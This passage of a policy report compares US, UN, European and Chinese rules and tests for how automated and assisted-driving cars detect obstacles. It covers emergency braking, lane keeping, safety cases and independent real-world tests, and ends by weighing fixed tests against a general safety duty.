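| FMVSS 127 (US) | 10 to 145 km/h | 10 to 73 km/h | No | No | No | Fixed tests |
| UN Regulation 157 | Up to the system's top speed (at most 130 km/h) | Standing, or crossing at up to 5 km/h | As stationary road users | If they block the lane | If they block the lane | Fixed tests and an audit |
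| UN Regulation 171 | Within declared limits | Within declared limits | Within declared limits | Within declared limits | Within declared limits | The maker's declaration, with checks |
| UN Regulation 185 | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | Safety case |
| Euro NCAP (a rating, not a law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Edge of the road | Fixed tests with variations |
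| GB 44721-2026 (China) | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | Safety case and confirmatory tests |

### The US emergency-braking rule

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created Standard 127, which will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines such a system as one that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users". But the requirements cover only pedestrians and a "lead vehicle", meaning one in the same lane and facing the same way as the car. The tests therefore don't cover a trailer across the road, like the one in the fatal Tesla crash described earlier.

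The system must brake for a lead vehicle at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, but the track tests stop well below 145 km/h. The car must avoid a stationary vehicle without help from a driver at speeds up to 80 km/h. In tests from 70 to 100 km/h, someone presses the brake pedal one second after the warning. Under the same assumptions as before, a car needs about 136 m to stop from 145 km/h, and no test measures whether the system detects a vehicle at that distance.

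The only object lying on the road in these tests is a steel plate 25 mm thick, like those road workers lay over trenches, which the car should ignore. The car fails if it brakes for the plate by 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more beyond what the driver's own braking would produce. This guards against the false alarms that metal objects cause in radar. Standard 127 has no test with an object on the road that is too tall to drive over, so a maker could pass by programming its system to ignore everything low and stationary.

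The test track is also dry and free of debris, with no bridges or signs overhead and no stray objects within 7.4 m of the car's path. Testers don't drive towards a low sun or in rain, fog or smoke. They test whether the car detects pedestrians in darkness, but not whether it detects other vehicles then. A car could therefore meet the standard and still fail in glare, fog and dust, the conditions at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla. The system must at least tell the driver when something obstructs a sensor and reduces its performance. This requirement clearly covers dirt on a lens, but it is less clear whether it covers glare.

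Carmakers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127. Harris, Cheatum and Brown report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' association argued that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety, and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court paused the case a month later.

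On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

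The test results support the carmakers' view that the standard is demanding. They also suggest that a US test with deer or ladders is a long way off, because current systems still struggle with the two kinds of object that their makers train them on most. Cyclists are more likely to be added next. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would extend the mandate to cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs, among others. In countries that apply UN rules, the emergency-braking standard for cars (Regulation 152) already includes a test with a bicycle.

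### Three UN regulations

A UN forum in Geneva writes vehicle rules that Europe, Japan and many other countries apply. Under these rules, an authority approves each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. US carmakers instead certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards.

Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives in one lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane from any speed at which it can operate. The blocked-lane requirement applies whatever the obstacle is, so it would cover a fallen tree or the barrier in Anhui. It is less clear whether it covers a plank across half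 the lane, though one of the tests uses a target that only partly blocks the lane.

A system that drives at up to 60 km/h must detect objects at least 46 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, a car can stop in that distance by braking at only

a = v² / (2·(d − v·t)) = 16.7² / (2 × (46 − 8.3)) = 3.7 m/s²

so the requirement leaves a good margin. Another test has a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, slightly slower than Elaine Herzberg walked in Tempe.

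Regulation 171 has applied since September 2024 to Level 2 systems, called driver control assistance systems in the regulation. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver remains responsible and must pay constant attention to the road. Makers must declare their system's limits and explain them to drivers. If a maker declares that its system does not respond to animals, a collision with a deer is consistent with that declaration. Drivers therefore rely largely on owner's manuals to learn the limits, and these can be vague, as Tesla's is. In 2026 countries were considering amendments that would revise the paragraphs on these limits, among other changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

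The newest UN regulation is for automated driving systems that need no human supervision. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum approved it in June 2026. It will be Regulation 185 and will cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Countries have at least six months to object before a new UN regulation takes effect, so this one was not yet in force in early December 2026.

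Under the regulation, makers must show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). They do this through a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A companion text for countries outside the UN approval system, including the United States and China, requires simulation, track tests, road tests and continued monitoring after the cars are on the road (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

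Under such a duty, a maker can't excuse hitting a chain by pointing out that no test included one. But the authority has to judge from the maker's own evidence whether the cars handle chains well enough. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, presents the rules as a beginning, not as definitive proof that the technology works.

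### Euro NCAP's ratings and the edge of the road

Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers. Its ratings have no legal force, but they influence what makers build because makers compete for five stars. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has applied since January and reached version 1.2 in July. Testers use soft dummies that look like a car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist or a pedestrian to cameras, radar and lidar. Euro NCAP has no standard dummy for a deer, a tyre or a fallen ladder. In the previous protocols, the tests with cars ran at up to 80 km/h, and most of those with pedestrians and cyclists ran at up to 60 km/h.

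Euro NCAP tests whether cars respond to the edge of the road. Its *Assisted Driving* defines emergency lane keeping as an automatic steering correction when the car is about to drift over a solid line, over the edge of the road or into other traffic. The current test protocol is *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*. In earlier versions of the road-edge test, the car travelled at 72 km/h and drifted towards the edge at 0.2 to 0.6 m/s. It passed if no more than part of a front wheel crossed the edge.

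The edge in that test was typically where tarmac meets grass or gravel. A system could find it from the change in colour and texture, but that wouldn't help it find a grey kerb or a concrete wall beside grey tarmac. The drift was also gentle. Walter Huang's Tesla accelerated sideways at roughly 1.2 m/s² in Mountain View, so it would have exceeded the fastest drift in the test after half a second. The test simulates an inattentive driver, and its results are weak evidence about a system that steers the wrong way by itself.

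Repeating a few fixed tests for years lets carmakers tune their cars to them. Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP told CarExpert (*Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing*) that the organisation needs to move away from "single point optimisations". Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) therefore varies the speed and starting position in the frontal tests, partly hides the target, and adds glare and other objects to the scene. Carmakers state how their cars will perform, and a laboratory checks the claims.

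Suppose there are 200 such combinations and a maker's claims are wrong for 10% of them. A laboratory that checks ten combinations at random will find at least one false claim with a probability of about

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

and with 20 checks the figure is 88%. This is a strong incentive to build a system that works throughout the range. The variations change the surroundings and leave the target the same, however, so they can't reveal how a car reacts to a target of an unfamiliar shape.

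According to Euro NCAP, the 2026 protocols also reward systems that intervene smoothly in everyday driving because drivers complained about intrusive ones. Carmakers therefore lose points if they raise the detection rate by accepting many more false alarms.

### China's new standards

Since the Xiaomi SU7 crash in Anhui in March 2025, China has issued three mandatory standards, none of which was in force as of early December 2026.

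GB 47955-2026, which covers Level 2 systems, takes effect first, on 1 January 2027. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) describes separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route, as the one in the SU7 did. It also describes requirements for data recording, user instructions and user training. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have Level 2 functions, and more than 30% can follow a navigation route.

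GB 39901-2025 makes performance requirements for automatic emergency braking compulsory from 1 January 2028, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026). The 2021 standard it replaces was only a recommendation. The new standard could help prevent crashes like the one in Anhui, but only if one of its test targets resembles the obstacle in the car's path.

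GB 44721-2026, which covers Levels 3 and 4, takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that it also covers remote assistance. *告别单一里程竞赛 安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* (殷 and 龚, 2026) describes the standard's two basic requirements. A system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, and it must not expose anyone to unreasonable risk. The authorities examine the manufacturer's processes and safety file, then run tests to confirm the file's claims.

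Makers also have to explain how the system handles extreme conditions and situations beyond its abilities. Distance driven in testing, which Chinese companies used to advertise as proof of quality, now counts only as supporting evidence. This is sensible because 10 million kilometres on a clear motorway may include very few animals and no chains.

### A list of hazards, and a method for finding the rest

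The most detailed official list of things a car might have to detect is in a research report, not a rule. NHTSA published the report, *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, in 2018. Besides vehicles and pedestrians, the list includes dogs, deer, shopping trolleys, ladders, pieces of tyre and construction equipment. Its examples of road edges are painted lines, kerbs, rails, concrete barriers and cones.

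The framework then pairs events with suitable responses, such as slowing down, stopping or moving sideways within the lane. An engineer could use it as a checklist to find untested cases, such as a deer at dusk. It doesn't specify how large a piece of tyre must be before a car has to react, or from what distance, so a regulator couldn't enforce it. The entry for "animals" is also so broad that engineers may not think to test for a hopping kangaroo or a cat under a parked taxi.

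ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard, deals with hazards nobody has listed. It covers danger that arises when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in ways the maker could foresee. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. Most of the failures in the earlier sections are the kind ISO 21448 covers. Uber's system, for example, reported no sensor faults in Tempe.

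The standard sorts driving situations into four groups. The examples here come from earlier sections.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the maker** | A plastic bag that the car can drive over | A stopped lorry that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lane |
| **Unknown to the maker** | An odd object that the car would avoid, though nobody has tested it | A hopping kangaroo, before Volvo tested its cars in Australia |

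The aim is to make both dangerous groups, the known and the unknown, as small as possible. Engineers first look for weaknesses in the design and conditions that could trigger them, such as low sun or worn lane lines. They test the system in the known dangerous situations, then either improve it or restrict where and when people can use it, as Tesla did by closing its taxi service at night. They look for unknown dangerous situations by driving in varied places, running simulations with random changes and studying incidents after release. When they find one, it joins the known group, and they then have to make it safe.

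Nobody can count unknown situations directly, but statisticians can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose a company's cars have recorded n objects on the road and f₁ kinds of object have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next object will be of a new kind is

P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

With 10,000 objects recorded and 60 kinds seen only once, the chance that the next object is of a new kind is 0.6%, or about one encounter in 170. If that figure hardly falls after the company drives much further, many kinds remain unseen. The estimate is valid only if future roads resemble past ones, and it gives a new kind of cardboard box the same weight as a new kind of steel ramp.

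ISO 21448 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It sets no maximum for the remaining risk, so two companies could follow it carefully and reach different conclusions about whether a car is ready.

### Thirty-six cars and a model boar

The Chinese car website Dongchedi tested several hazards that most rules leave out. In July 2025 it published tests that it ran with the state broadcaster CCTV on 36 cars with Level 2 systems. The tests covered 15 scenarios, nine in cities and six on a motorway. Electrek's *A Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes most of the motorway scenarios. They included a work site at night where the car had to merge while a parked lorry stuck out into the lane, an unlit car standing across two lanes, and a model wild boar that shot across the road.

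| | Runs | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 6 scenarios | 183 | 44 | 24% |
| City, 9 scenarios (26 cars) | 233 | 103 | 44% |
| All | 416 | 147 | 35% |

*Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (ChinaEVHome, 2025) gives the numbers of runs and passes. No car passed everything. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X did best on the motorway, with five passes out of six, according to *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (Profit, 2025), and the Model X was reportedly the only car that avoided the boar. iChongqing reports that 47% of the cars avoided danger at the work site with the lorry and 58% stopped for a child who ran into the road. The child result is striking because pedestrians are among the few hazards that almost every rule covers.

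The results caused an uproar. Huawei's car alliance declined to comment on the "so-called test". Critics objected that conditions, such as the position of surrounding traffic, varied between runs. Each car had only one attempt at each scenario, so a car that would pass nine times in ten could have failed by chance. Dongchedi replied that people had misused its videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*. It presented the tests as education for drivers. Regulators repeated that the driver remains fully responsible.

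The objections are good reasons not to rank cars that differ by one or two passes. They don't explain away the overall result. The cars made about five motorway runs each. If every run had the same 24% chance of a pass, a car would fail all five with a probability of

0.76⁵ = 25%

and about nine of the 36 cars would have no passes at all. In fact 15 models had none, so the cars probably differed in ability as well as luck. Nor is it likely that an average car would reach Tesla's five out of six by chance.

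These systems rely on a driver, but the tests measured what happens when the driver does nothing, so a failed run means that the driver would have had to intervene. The scenarios left drivers little time to do so, and many people trust their car more than a 24% pass rate would justify.

A Chinese state-linked institute later tested more than 40 models in over 50 scenarios, including animals crossing a motorway. GMT8 Press's *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports the institute's conclusion that the technology had improved significantly, but gives no pass rates to compare with Dongchedi's.

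### Fixed tests or a general duty

Regulators disagree about whether to list hazards. The US approach depends partly on the law, which requires safety standards to be objective so that a maker can certify its own car and NHTSA can repeat the test and get the same result. A standard can therefore require that a car not hit a vehicle dummy when approaching it at 80 km/h, but not simply that it pose no unreasonable risk. When NHTSA wrote Standard 127, it considered letting makers document a sound development process instead of passing the false-alarm test, but decided to keep the test.

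But carmakers have little reason to make their systems detect objects that aren't on the list. NHTSA's tests at the time of the Mountain View crash would not have revealed that Tesla's emergency braking wasn't designed to detect a crash attenuator.

A general duty covers the attenuator, the chain and the cat without naming them, but it is hard to decide whether a maker has met it. China uses a competent, attentive driver as the comparison, and NHTSA used much the same idea when it told Waymo that its cars had hit objects a competent driver would avoid. To apply this comparison, someone has to determine what such a driver would do.

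For motorway traffic, the guidance in Regulation 157 describes a model driver who takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). From 60 km/h this driver stops in about 38 m, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. If the model driver could have avoided a vehicle that cut in, the automated system must avoid it too. The required performance can therefore be calculated, but only for objects that a person would certainly notice. The model doesn't include the distance at which a competent driver would see a thin chain or a grey kitten.

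A safety case is also hard to support with evidence. Showing a low failure rate takes thousands of encounters for closed freeway lanes alone, and the case has to cover many kinds of hazard. The maker also chooses which evidence to present. An authority that read only Waymo's file in June would probably have believed that the update had fixed the problem, as the company presumably did.

The two approaches work better together. An authority could require a safety case and then run surprise tests on its claims. China's confirmatory tests could serve this purpose if makers don't know them in advance. The tests could also define an obstacle by its size. For example, a rule might require a car to avoid any solid object more than 20 cm high and 50 cm wide, with the tester choosing the object on the day. Such a rule would be objective, and makers could not pass it by training their systems to recognise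 one more category of object. The image benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* already discourages tuning in a similar way by keeping its labels secret.

The rule would need a second test with harmless objects, like the steel plate test, to limit false alarms. The minimum size of object a car must detect would have to be large at first, because small objects are hard to detect at motorway distances.

NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess driverless cars, and expects eventually to identify driving skills that need objective, practicable and repeatable tests. A test with a solid obstacle in the lane would easily meet those criteria. It would be harder to write a test of whether a car recognizes that a row of cones closes a lane, because the rule would have to specify the number and spacing of cones that count as a closure.
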